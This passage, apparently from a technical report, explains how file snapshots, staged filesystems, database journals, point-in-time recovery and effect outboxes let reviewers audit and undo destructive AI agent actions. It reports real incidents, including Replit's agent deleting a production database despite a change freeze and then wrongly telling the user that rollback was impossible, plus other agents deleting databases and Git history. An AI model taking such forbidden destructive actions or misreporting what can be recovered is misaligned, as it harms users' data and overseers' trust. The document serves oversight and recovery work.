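All five tools save files on disk but not running programs. A snapshot's recovery boundary is the line between the state it restores and the state it leaves alone, and these tools often restore less than a user would guess. Suppose the office had kept its recordings on a local disk instead of a cloud drive, in a folder that was not under Git. Neither Docker Agent nor Hermes would have saved an hour-long interview. Docker Agent does nothing in a folder that is not under Git, and Hermes skips files over 10 MB, while an hour of audio at 64 kilobits per second takes about 29 MB.

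Ignored files cause a similar problem in software projects. Developers set Git to ignore passwords, local databases and generated data, mostly to keep the project's history tidy and safe to share. Docker Agent copies that list, so the list also determines what a reviewer can recover. Leaving some files out is reasonable, since snapshots can hold complete file contents. The guidance for OpenCode, another coding tool that saves to a hidden Git database, is to treat its data directory as sensitive.

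AgentRewind keeps separate copies of the Git history of any repository in a subfolder, but not of one at the top of the workspace. In one of the 290 reports, an agent that meant to clear a build folder ran the deletion from the top of the project and destroyed the Git history, including at least 76 commits that the developer had not yet sent to a server. AgentRewind could have restored the working files after that accident, but not those commits.

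AgentRewind's snapshots record only one permission setting, whether a file is executable, so they do not show who could read or change a file just before an action.

A missing snapshot is hard to interpret. Hermes takes none if nothing has changed since the last one, if it has already saved that directory during the turn, if the directory is too large, or if Git is not installed. If a snapshot fails, the tool runs anyway. Hermes also recognises destructive shell commands from a list that includes `rm` and `mv`. Zhong and colleagues found that filters of this kind fail because there are many ways to get the same effect, such as calling Python's own delete function. Snapshots that depend on such a list presumably have the same weakness.

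Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves only the files that its own editing tools change. According to Anthropic, it cannot rewind changes made by shell commands, and it usually does not track edits by subagents, the helper agents that it starts for parts of a task. Rewinding would not restore the recordings if the agent had deleted them with `rm`, but it would fully reverse edits made to a text file with the editing tools.

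Whenever Hermes's file tools write a file, Hermes stores a fingerprint of the contents. If the file no longer matches the fingerprint during a rollback, Hermes treats it as edited by a person and leaves it unchanged. A reviewer could use the same fingerprints to separate the agent's edits from later ones, as long as the agent used the file tools and not a shell command.

A snapshot's boundary matters most when the agent's work lies outside it. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a task in which an agent's progress sat in a database outside the project folder, saved the machine partway through, and had new agents continue. Agents that started from a snapshot of the whole machine finished the task in four of five attempts. Agents that received only the Git changes failed all five, as did agents that started from scratch. On another task, where the progress was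 in the project's own files, the Git changes were enough in all four attempts. These samples are tiny, and Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the sandboxes they used. Still, a reviewer who had only the Git changes from the first task would have had no sign that the database existed. Zhong and colleagues found harm outside the project in 42% of the cases they examined.

### Staging every change with YoloFS

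Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which moves the recording into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that handles every read and write. The name refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking for approval. YoloFS covers the whole disk, and the agent's commands can reach files only through it, so it records a change whether the agent used an editing tool, a shell command or a script.

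The agent sees what looks like the ordinary disk and can change anything it has permission to change. The real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. Three structures make this work:

- The file store holds the contents of every file that the agent has created or changed, each under a number.
- The map lists each path that differs from the real disk and where its contents are now: in a numbered file in the store, in an original file at some other path, or nowhere, if the agent deleted it.
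- The journal gets a new line whenever the map changes, and the line includes what the path pointed to before.

Suppose the recordings are on a local disk and the agent runs a script that edits an index, renames a recording and then deletes it.

| Step | The map afterwards | Previous value in the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Edit `index.csv` | `index.csv` points to stored file 1 | The original `index.csv` |
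| Rename `interview-07.wav` to `tmp.wav` | `tmp.wav` points to the original `interview-07.wav`, and the old name to nothing | The original `interview-07.wav` under the old name, nothing under the new one |
| Delete `tmp.wav` | `tmp.wav` points to nothing | The original `interview-07.wav` |

The renaming copies no data, so it is fast even for large files. The last line of the journal shows that the "temporary" file was an interview, while the action log might contain only the name of the script. The recording is still on the disk.

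When the agent finishes, YoloFS replays the journal and gives the user a list of what the agent added, changed, renamed and deleted. The user can accept the changes, reject them, or leave them staged for later. The agent cannot accept or reject them. If the user accepts, YoloFS deletes the recording. If the user rejects, it clears both the file store and the journal, so anyone who wants evidence of what the agent attempted has to copy both first.

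### Snapshots that keep the abandoned branch

With staging alone, the reviewer would see only the combined result of the whole session. To separate the commands, YoloFS by default adds a marker to the journal after each one. The lines between two markers form a segment, which contains one command's changes. Each line includes the previous value, so software can work out what a segment changed from that segment alone. For each path, the first previous value gives the path's state at the start of the segment, and replaying the lines gives its state at the end.

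Each marker starts a new generation, and each file in the store carries the number of the generation in which it was created. When a later command opens an older stored file for writing, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. But repeated writes to a stored file within a single command change it in place and add no new journal line. If a script wrote a useful list to a file and then overwrote the list during the same command, the snapshot would contain only the second version.

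An agent that notices a mistake can go back to an earlier marker, which Zhong and colleagues call "travel". YoloFS keeps the journal intact, adds a marker that names the destination, and starts a new segment. Their example has four segments, and the table adds a possible story about the recordings.

| Segment | How it starts | What the agent does | Part of the final state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of the session | Edits the index | Yes |
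| 1 | Snapshot, marker 1 | Deletes the recordings | Yes |
| 2 | Travel back to marker 1 | Moves the recordings to an archive folder instead | No |
| 3 | Travel to marker 2, where segment 1 had ended | Reports that the space is free | Yes |

To rebuild the final state, the software works backwards from segment 3. That segment began with a jump to marker 2, so the software skips segment 2, which lies between the marker and the jump. It continues back through segments 1 and 0, then replays the live segments, 0, 1 and 3, in order. Segment 2 is dead, meaning it contributes nothing to the final files.

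For an auditor, the dead segment may be the most valuable part of the journal. Segment 2 shows that the agent had a way to move the recordings, had permission to do so, and had thought of it, whereas the final files show only that it deleted them. Those are most of the facts a reviewer needs to decide whether a milder action was available, and they come from something the agent did, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust its list of rejected plans. Some older filesystems, such as ZFS, discard everything after the restored snapshot during a rollback, which would have destroyed this evidence.

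A staged move proves less than a real one. For instance, it may not test whether the archive has 210 GB free. Travel to an earlier state also does not undo external effects, meaning consequences outside the recovery boundary. If the agent emailed the analyst during segment 2 to announce the new location, the email would still be in her inbox.

The journal also records every file access that YoloFS blocked or referred to the user, with the outcome, and every change to the access rules. It has no such entries for accesses that the rules already allowed, so it doesn't show everything the agent read.

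### Testing YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Some effects were visible in a readable script, and others were inside compiled programs. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without YoloFS, and gave the agent no hint to look for damage. The agent failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks without YoloFS. With YoloFS, it received a list of changed files after every command, and in 8 tasks it recognised the damage and went back to the earlier snapshot without being prompted.

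In the other three cases, the agent read the list and accepted the damage. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent noticed this but took it for normal behaviour. An installer overwrote the project's settings with defaults, and the agent judged the new contents safe. A repair tool reset two configuration files, and the agent took the changes for expected fixes. YoloFS still held all three sets of changes in staging, so the user could have rejected them.

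These three cases resemble the office clean-up more than the other eight do. An agent told to free space would expect to see the deletion of a large folder on the list, so it would have had no reason to go back. The recordings would have survived only if the manager had read the list, recognised the folder and thought of the analyst. The experiment did not test whether people do that. It also used projects of 10 to 41 lines, where a deleted file is easier to spot than in a folder of thousands.

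A second test covered 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as moving or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and had to stop for the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. The test program approved every request, so the test measured how often a user would be interrupted but not how well a user would decide. OpenAI's Codex without YoloFS did about as well as Claude Code with it, completing every task with 0.4 interruptions per task. YoloFS slowed work only slightly. Read and write times for staged files were within 2% of normal, and accepting more than 100,000 changed files at the end of a long programming session added 3.5 seconds.

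### Saving files and program memory together

YoloFS does not save the memory of running programs, and restoring files without it can cause new damage. Suppose an agent deletes half of a customer list and a running program then loads what remains. If someone restores only the files, the disk has the full list again, but the program still has the short one and may write it back over the restored copy. If someone restores only the program's memory, that memory refers to customers whose records are no longer on the disk. A reviewer who combines snapshots of files and memory taken at slightly different moments could reconstruct a state that never existed.

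*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's files and the memory of its running programs together. In the paper's recorded runs, a step changed on average about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the program memory, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. It saves them when the agent's program has finished an action and has no file half-written.

DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers and writes all changes to the top one. To take a snapshot, it freezes that layer and adds an empty one above it. To restore a snapshot, it switches back to the stack it recorded earlier. It saves memory using fork, an operating-system function that duplicates a running program and lets the two copies share memory by copy-on-write. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template. In the background, a Linux tool called CRIU also writes the changed memory to storage, in case DeltaBox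 has to remove the template to make room for others. DeltaBox lists a snapshot as available only when its files and memory are both in place, so a crash halfway through cannot leave a mismatched pair in the list.

To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches the layers and forks the template again. This took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the template was gone and DeltaBox had to use the CRIU copy. Taking a snapshot took 10.83 milliseconds, but DeltaBox does this while the agent waits for the language model to respond, so it added no delay. Dong and colleagues timed five alternatives on the same kind of task, in which an agent repairs software and often backtracks.

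| Method | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms, hidden | 1.86 ms |
| E2B (whole virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox (whole virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Firecracker (virtual machine's memory) with disk snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Copied files, then re-running every command | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

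Part of the difference comes from what each method saves. A virtual machine is a complete simulated computer, and E2B and CubeSandbox save all of it. DeltaBox leaves out the program that handles network connections, the operating system's core, and files outside the task folder it manages. It would probably not save the database in Graviet and Shah's experiment, so a reviewer of that task would do better with one of the slower methods.

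*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also saves files and running programs together, and records how to offset changes on outside services. This made agents take 1% to 3% longer on system and database administration. Each snapshot can include a short description of the state and of what happened when an agent last continued from it. These notes would help a reviewer, because a folder full of snapshots is otherwise hard to search.

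### What cheap snapshots change for an audit

At E2B's measured speed, saving the state before each of 300 tool calls would delay the agent by more than five minutes. With DeltaBox, the same 300 snapshots take about three seconds in total, and the agent doesn't have to wait for them. This makes it practical for developers to save before every call, which gives the reviewer the state at $t_0$ itself instead of one from several actions earlier. Hermes takes at most one snapshot per directory per turn, so an agent could write a summary of the interviews and delete it later in the same turn without any snapshot containing it.

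A reviewer who has snapshots from before and after an action can find the lost files by listing what is in the first and missing from the second, then search for other copies. This doesn't require a rollback, because the reviewer can usually read the saved files without restarting anything. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) discusses how restoring a snapshot to a running agent can cause new errors.

Developers are less certain to keep the snapshots a reviewer wants. They may take snapshots because agents might do better work if they can go back. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62% of a set of long engineering tasks when it could only continue forwards, and 88% when it could go back using AgentRewind. Graviet and Shah found the opposite on five programming tasks, where 17 of 25 runs succeeded with fresh attempts and 6 succeeded when continuing from snapshots, with the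 same budget. Developers who take snapshots for performance also have little use for the branches their agents abandoned. To save memory, DeltaBox can delete snapshots that the agent's search can no longer return to. In the story about the recordings, these could include the snapshot in which the agent had moved them to the archive. Claude Code's snapshots expire after about 30 days by default, whichever branch they belong to.

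Whoever configured the agent could also have turned snapshots on, and a reviewer should record whether they did, since Docker Agent, Hermes and Gemini CLI all leave them off by default. Snapshots of ordinary project edits take so few resources that there is now little reason to work without them. The office case is harder, because a snapshot of the recordings would have occupied the 210 GB that the manager wanted back. To keep the recordings recoverable for another week, she would have had to find that space on another disk or put up with a full drive until the analyst had answered the journal.

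## Database journals and point-in-time recovery

File snapshots are often off by default, but most databases always keep a journal because they need it to recover from a crash. If an administrator saves the older parts of that journal, a reviewer can rebuild the data as it stood a second before an agent's action.

Suppose the research office keeps a list of its interviewees in PostgreSQL, an open-source database system. The manager tells an agent to tidy the list, and at 14:07:31 the agent deletes the entries for everyone the office has not contacted in fourteen months.

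### Transactions and write-ahead logging

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* gives the example of a bank that moves $100 from Alice's account to Bob's. The database has to lower one balance and raise the other, and a crash between the two steps must not leave Bob with money that Alice still has. The bank's program sends BEGIN, then the changes, then COMMIT, which makes them permanent. Until the commit, no other user can see the changes, and the program can cancel them all with ROLLBACK. It can also set a savepoint partway through and cancel only what came after it.

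Databases keep this guarantee through a crash by using write-ahead logging, which means writing a description of each change to the journal, on permanent storage, before overwriting the old data there. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes an influential version of the method. A typical journal entry contains the information needed to undo or redo the change. If someone raises an interviewee's fee from $40 to $50, the entry may hold the old and new values, or a pair of instructions such as "subtract 10" and "add 10". Each entry has a number and usually a pointer to the same transaction's previous entry, so software can trace one transaction back without reading other transactions' entries.

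A transaction counts as complete only when its journal entries, including one for the commit, are on permanent storage. The database can write the changed data later. After a crash, ARIES repeats any changes in the journal that had not reached the stored data, then undoes the changes made by transactions that never committed.

ARIES also adds journal entries for the changes it makes during a rollback. If an agent deleted the interviewees from the list inside a transaction, looked at the result and rolled back, the list would look untouched, but the journal could still show the attempt.

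### Why a rollback is useless after the commit

ROLLBACK cancels an open transaction but can't undo a committed one. PostgreSQL treats a statement sent without BEGIN as its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds. Some client libraries send BEGIN and COMMIT automatically, so a reviewer who finds a DELETE in the action log also has to find out how the agent's tool handled transactions.

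The agent's options depended on whether it used an explicit transaction. If it opened one at 14:06:50, deleted the rows and committed at 14:07:31, it had up to 41 seconds to check the result and roll back the deletion. It would not have had that chance if it had sent the DELETE without opening a transaction.

Even if the journal still contains the old values, an administrator can't safely restore them without checking what has happened since. Colleagues may have read or changed the same data, and the old values could overwrite their work. Reversing a committed change therefore takes a new change. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical database updates to a fixed script that also writes an "undo file" describing either the original state or the exact inverse operation. For the office, this file would contain the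 deleted interviewees.

Mohan and colleagues designed ARIES for three kinds of failure: a transaction that stops partway, a system crash that wipes the computer's memory, and the loss of a disk. A mistaken deletion is none of these, because the database carried out the command correctly. Administrators can still use the method for a lost disk, restoring an older full copy and replaying the journal, but stop just before the mistake.

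### Rebuilding the state at 14:07:30

Point-in-time recovery is the name for this early stop. The office finished its last full copy at 02:00. Since then, its server has been sending the journal to an archive on another machine in pieces called segments, normally 16 MB each, and the archive reaches 14:05:00. Adapted for a review, the procedure in PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* has five steps:

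1. Save the rest of the journal from the server's disk. If the server is still running, an administrator can force it to archive the unfinished segment.
2. Load the 02:00 copy onto an empty machine.
3. Give that machine access to the whole journal and set 14:07:30 as the stopping point.
4. Start the database, which replays 12 hours, 7 minutes and 30 seconds of changes and then stops.
5. Inspect the result, and start again with a different stopping point if the time was wrong.

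How close the office can get to the deletion depends on what survives.

| What survives | Latest state before the deletion that the office can rebuild | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy, archive and server's disk | 14:07:30 | Nothing, unless someone made a change in the final second |
| Full copy and archive | 14:05:00 | The last 2 minutes 31 seconds |
| Full copy only | 02:00 | 12 hours, 7 minutes and 31 seconds |
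| None of them, because the retention period has passed | None | Everything |

The gap of 2 minutes 31 seconds arises because PostgreSQL archives a segment only when it is complete. On a quiet database, a segment can take hours to fill. PostgreSQL has a setting that forces a new segment at regular intervals. An interval of about a minute, which the documentation describes as reasonable, would have limited the office's gap to roughly that length. An agent can act much faster than that. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, a Claude agent deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds.

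If the server's disk is gone, the reviewer also can't tell what colleagues did during the gap. Someone may have added an interviewee at 14:06, and neither the copy nor the archive would show it.

The time available to notice a mistake can be shorter than the retention period. Suppose the office deletes each full copy after seven days, and the agent acted on a Monday afternoon. The last copy from before the deletion was made at 02:00 that morning and will be deleted at 02:00 the following Monday, so the office has about six and a half days to notice the mistake. Copies from Tuesday onwards don't contain the missing people, and the journal can't be replayed from a copy that no longer exists.

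Choosing the stopping point is harder than the example suggests. PostgreSQL can stop at a time, a named restore point or a particular transaction, but according to its documentation, no tool reliably identifies which transaction number to use. A reviewer who uses a time has to check whether the harness's clock matches the database's. If the harness's clock runs two seconds ahead, the deletion recorded in the action log at 14:07:31 happened at 14:07:29 by the database's clock, and a copy restored to 14:07:30 would already lack the interviewees. A harness could avoid this problem by creating a named restore point before each destructive call.

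The recovered copy also includes any permissions an administrator set with database commands, such as which accounts could delete from the list. PostgreSQL keeps its rules on who may connect in separate configuration files, which the journal does not cover, so the reviewer needs a backup of those files to recover the rules.

### Restoring into a separate copy

PostgreSQL's published procedure replaces the damaged database with the recovered one, which makes sense for getting a service running again but can do serious harm in an audit. If a reviewer at 17:00 restored the live database to its state at 14:07:30, almost three hours of other people's work would be lost. PostgreSQL also restores everything on a database server together, so the reviewer can't limit the damage by restoring only the list of interviewees.

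The reviewer should therefore use a separate copy, preferably on another machine. A new folder on the same machine may not be enough, because PostgreSQL can store some tables outside its main folder. If the journal records the creation of such a storage location, replaying it on the same machine overwrites that location's original contents. Once the separate copy is running, the reviewer can compare it with the live list and let the office decide which rows to put back.

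Sometimes an administrator has restored over the live database before the audit begins. PostgreSQL then starts a new timeline, a separately numbered series of journal segments, so that later changes don't overwrite the old history. The reviewer can still rebuild the database as it stood at 16:00 on the abandoned timeline if the archive holds the segments for that afternoon. A history file shows when the new timeline branched off, and the administrator can add a note to it explaining why.

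### What copies, journals, row history and branches reveal

Point-in-time recovery uses a full copy of the database and a journal, but reviewers can also learn from each separately. Some databases offer two more records, row history and branches.

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The contents of every table at one moment | Anything that people added and removed between two copies |
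| Journal | Changes to the data, in order | What anyone read; usually the wording of the command |
| Row history | Earlier versions of each row and the period when each was current | Tables for which nobody turned it on |
| Branch | A working database as of a past moment | Anything older than the service's retention period |

SQL Server, MariaDB and some other databases offer system-versioned tables, which record row history. When someone changes or deletes a row, the database keeps the old version with its start and end times. The reviewer can query the live database for the list as it stood at 14:07:30, which takes seconds and needs no restoration. But an agent with enough permissions to alter tables may be able to turn the history off or delete it.

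Row history alone doesn't show who made a change. *Debugging Transactions and Tracking their Provenance with Reenactment* (2017) presents a debugger that gets this information from the database's audit log. The debugger shows past transactions on a timeline, with the user, the session, and the text and time of each command. For each version of a row, it also shows the transaction that created it and the earlier versions it came from. A reviewer could use the debugger to separate the agent's changes from a colleague's, provided the agent had its own database account.

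A branch is a second version of the database that shares unchanged data with the original by copy-on-write. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes how Neon, a hosting company for PostgreSQL databases, "instantly" creates a branch from an exact past moment without copying all the data. The article is on Neon's own site, so "instantly" may be slightly exaggerated. Branches are particularly useful for an option audit because the reviewer can test commands in them without changing the live data. To find out whether the agent could have marked the old interviewees as inactive, the reviewer can open a branch at 14:07:30, run that command with the agent's permissions and see whether it succeeds.

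A standby server, which takes over if the main one fails, can't replace any of these. Pigsty, a distribution of PostgreSQL, warns that a standby also copies an accidental deletion. A standby that deliberately runs an hour behind would still have the deleted data, but only for an hour after the deletion.

None of the four records shows what the agent read. A query that only reads data changes nothing, so the journal doesn't record it. Suppose the agent asked at 14:07:10 whether any of the old interviewees had appointments coming up, searched the wrong table and found none. The agent's activity in the journal would begin with the deletion. If the action log contains the text of the query, the reviewer can run it on a copy restored to 14:07:10 and probably get the result that the agent got.

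### Recomputing history with one change altered

A reviewer can use a database's history to calculate part of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, although no record shows it. A "historical what-if query" computes how the data would look now if one past change had been different. Arab and Glavic used the term in 2017, and in 2022 they and Campbell published an efficient way to answer such queries.

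Suppose the list contained four people before the deletion. The office owed Adams and Brown $40 each for their interviews, and Chen and Diaz $50 each. Four changes followed.

| Time | Who | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07:31 | Agent | Deletes Chen and Diaz |
| 14:30 | Finance officer | Adds $10 to every interviewee's fee |
| 15:10 | Researcher | Adds Evans, with a fee of $50 |
| 15:20 | Receptionist | Changes a room booking |

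The list now contains Adams, Brown and Evans at $50 each, so the office appears to owe $150. Copying Chen and Diaz back from the state at 14:07:30 would restore their old $50 fees, without the later increase. The what-if query reruns the later changes without the deletion, which gives Chen and Diaz $60 each and a total of $270.

*Ultraverse* (2022) gives a formula for removing one query from the history. In simpler notation, it is

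$$D' = \text{run}\big(\text{undo}(D;\, q_1, \dots, q_n);\; q_2, \dots, q_n\big).$$

Here $D$ is the present database, $D'$ is the recomputed one, $q_1$ is the query to remove, and $q_2$ to $q_n$ are the later queries. In the example, the software undoes all four changes and then runs the last three. *Ultraverse* proves that the software can leave alone any later query that does not depend on the altered one and still end in a consistent state. It could therefore leave the room booking in place. On a real database with thousands of unrelated changes, this could save a lot of work.

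For an option audit, replacing the action is often more useful than removing it. The software can undo the same changes, run a milder command that marks Chen and Diaz as inactive, and then run the other commands. The reviewer can then see whether the milder command would have interfered with anyone's later work.

The method holds other people's later transactions fixed, which can make the answer wrong. Suppose the researcher added Evans only because her study needed three people and the list had shrunk to two. If Chen and Diaz had still been on it, she would have added nobody, and the office would owe $220 instead of $270. The journal shows that she added Evans but not why, so the reviewer would have to ask her. The calculation is reliable for the fee increase, which applied to whoever was on the list, but much less reliable for anything a person decided after looking at the list.

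A fixed transaction may also fail on the second run. In an example from *Debugging Transactions and Tracking their Provenance with Reenactment*, a hypothetical change forces another transaction to abort. If the office's database allowed at most four interviewees, the entry for Evans would fail in the same way. The recomputed history would then contain an error message that nobody saw, and no indication of what the researcher would have done about it.

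*HypeR* (2022) answers what-if questions by using a probabilistic causal approach to estimate how other values would respond to a change. In principle this could account for the researcher's reaction, but it would need a model of what makes researchers add people and enough past cases to fit it, and a small office probably has neither.

### The Replit case

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, after he had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying the agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback could not restore databases. Lemkin posted about the deletion on July 18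 and reported on July 19 that the rollback had worked.

The evidence against the agent's statement was already public. In May, Soto had described how Replit rolls back code and data together, typically with up to seven days of history. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among those a rollback reverses. A Replit spokesperson later told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated, and that the company had since made it search the documentation before answering such questions.

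After the deletion, the data could still be restored, but only for seven days. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent two weeks rebuilding the database by hand, he would have lost the chance to restore it. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's account.

The agent also said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A reviewer could use a journal to confirm the deletion and its time, but not the empty results, because a journal doesn't record reads. To check those results, the reviewer would need the text of the queries and a copy of the database as it was when they ran.

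Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases. Replit now bars its agent from modifying the live database. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can restore the live database to a chosen moment within the last 7 days on the cheaper Core plan, or 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. A customer who moves from Pro to Core keeps only 7 days, so a billing change alone could remove the option of undoing a mistake from three weeks ago.

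Restoring the live database does not restore the application's code. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that rolling back the application restores the development database only if the user selects it, and never restores the live one. A reviewer therefore has to restore the code and the database separately, to the same moment. These rules differ from those in the 2025 guide that The Stack quoted, so a reviewer auditing an old incident needs the documentation from that date.

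### A backup that did not work

A finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge* disappeared from a server in October 2026, and the backup failed when the production company, Mastiff, needed it. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reports that several hundred days of work were gone and that the premiere moved from November 22 to some time in 2027. The lost work was video, but point-in-time recovery of a database also depends on a usable copy.

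The agent's part in this is uncertain, because the claim that it was involved comes from unnamed sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster TV4 first said that it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then said that no agent had acted on its own, and that the main problem was Mastiff's backup. Only after that did TV4 blame human error. Most of these accounts would fit a person having given an agent too much access or a bad instruction, but TV4 has not published the details of its investigation.

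The backup failure matters to an audit regardless of who deleted the files. If the backup had stopped working before the deletion, Mastiff was already unable to restore the season from it, although staff may have believed otherwise. In that case, the deletion destroyed the only finished edit. An auditor who assumed the backup worked would attribute the whole loss to the deletion and miss the earlier failure that made it permanent. The published reports don't give a date for the backup failure.

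PostgreSQL's documentation describes one way a backup can fail unnoticed. The server hands each finished journal segment to a copying command that the administrator has chosen, and deletes or reuses its own copy if the command reports success. But some commands report success without saving anything. One common version of the Unix `cp` command does this, with a certain option, if a file of the same name already exists.

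One such error can make hours of history unrecoverable, because recovery needs an unbroken journal. If the office's archive lacks the segment from 09:00, a replay from the 02:00 copy can't get past 09:00, even if every later segment is intact. An entry that reads "backup successful" is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have restored the data. A dated record of a test restoration is much stronger evidence. Without one, the reviewer should try the recovery on a spare machine before listing it among the options people had.

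## Journals for actions on outside services

A database journal covers only what happens inside the database. Suppose the office's agent pays Adams her $50 fee through the bank at 16:00 and emails her a confirmation. An administrator can rebuild the list of interviewees as it stood at 15:59, but Adams will still have the money and the email. The restored list would also show her fee as unpaid, so somebody might pay her again.

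### The output commit problem

This problem is much older than AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) uses "outside world" for everything that cannot roll back with the system. A printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't retrieve the money it has handed out. Before a system sends a message to the outside world, it therefore has to make sure that it can recover the state it sent the message from, whatever fails later. Engineers call this the output commit problem. Strom and Yemini addressed it in 1985, and a patent on the same subject, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, gives the rule that a message may leave the system once all the earlier messages that led to it are on permanent storage.

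For the office, this means saving the instruction to pay Adams, and everything else that led to the payment, before contacting the bank. The office can then explain the payment even if the system crashes at 16:01. The saved record helps an auditor, but it doesn't reverse a payment to the wrong person.

The classic recovery methods also assume that a program will do the same thing again if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. They log every event that could have turned out differently, such as an incoming message, and replay those events after a crash. An AI model may return a different response to the same request, so the harness has to log each response word for word and replay it instead of calling the model again.

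Engineers have three main ways to limit the damage from a mistaken action on an outside service. They can delay the action until the task is complete, prepare a way to reverse it, or offset its effects afterwards.

### Holding the effect back until commit

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, place a layer between agents and their tools. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that declares which resources a call touches and whether anyone can undo its effect. Bank transfers and emails count as irreversible, so Atomix would handle Adams's payment and email as follows:

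1. The agent requests the payment and the email. The adapters keep both requests and tell the agent that they are in a queue.
2. Atomix records what the agent read and which effects it may cause.
3. Once every call has returned, the program that coordinates the agents seals the transaction, and Atomix rejects any later addition.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
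5. If the transaction commits, Atomix sends the payment and the email. If it aborts, Atomix discards them.

The fourth step prevents an agent from acting on information that another agent is about to change. Each transaction $T$ has a number $e(T)$ that gives its place in a common order, and each resource $r$ has a frontier, which moves up to a number only when all transactions below that number that touch $r$ have finished. If $\mathcal R(T)$ is the set of resources that $T$ read or may change, Atomix commits only if

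$$\text{frontier}(r) \geq e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal R(T).$$

Suppose the payment is transaction 7 and a colleague's agent is still correcting Adams's bank details in transaction 5. The frontier for her details can't pass 5, so the payment waits. If the correction changes details that the paying agent has already read, Atomix aborts the payment before any money is sent.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, for reasons such as a failed tool or a timed-out call. Atomix released none of them. A method that only compensates afterwards released 400, and one that reruns the agent from a checkpoint released 200. All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails. The researchers built simplified versions of the competing methods, so the numbers may not match those of commercial products. When they deliberately gave the email tool the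 wrong class, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails were sent. A reviewer therefore needs the version of the adapter that was in use at the time, since a mistake in its declaration could explain why an effect was wrongly released.

Some actions on outside services can succeed while others fail, even if a system holds them all back first. Atomix, for example, releases a payment and then an email, and the email can fail after the payment has gone through. Atomix then records which action went through and which failed.

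*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps pending actions in an "effect outbox". Each entry contains the destination, links to the content and to the earlier results behind it, the state of the agent's authority, a code for detecting duplicates, and the release status. Before a commit, it also writes a manifest of the file changes, deletions and outside effects it is about to carry out.

The outbox is good evidence of an option to stop the agent. If the payment entered the outbox at 16:00 and left at 16:20, the finance officer had 20 minutes to cancel it, provided she could see the outbox and had the authority to cancel payments. Cancelled entries also show what the agent tried to do. Cordon's rules require a lasting record of every approval, commit decision and change in an effect's status.

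After a crash, Cordon preserves the status of pending and cancelled effects. It resends an effect it had already dispatched only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If a command had started and left only some of its receipts, Cordon flags it for manual review, because incomplete receipts can't prove how far the command got. An auditor should also treat such a command as unresolved and look for evidence elsewhere.

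Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows in which the individual steps looked reasonable but the combination broke a rule. Cordon prevented all 45 harmful effects, while versions of existing defences prevented 14 and detected another five too late. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score probably overstates how well it would do on other workflows.

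Holding back an action works badly when the agent needs the real response, such as a booking reference, to continue. Atomix lets an agent make a hotel reservation immediately because someone can cancel it later, and cancelling is one of the other two methods.

### Recording an inverse before acting

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early system for language models, pairs each action with an undo-action. For a call to an outside service, GoEX looks for the undo-action in a table called the reversion set. If the table has no entry, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. This is meant to limit the model to one mistake per reversal. Developers who want more certainty can fill in the table themselves and allow only actions that they know how to reverse.

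Identifying an undo command requires its arguments as well as its name. Patil and colleagues point out that deleting a Slack message reverses sending one only if the delete command has the right arguments, such as how many messages to delete.

For databases, GoEX can leave the transaction open until the user accepts the result, which makes the undo reliable but may keep other users waiting. Alternatively, it can commit immediately and rely on an undo command the model has written. It tests such a command by having the model build a small imitation of the database, then running the action and the undo on it.

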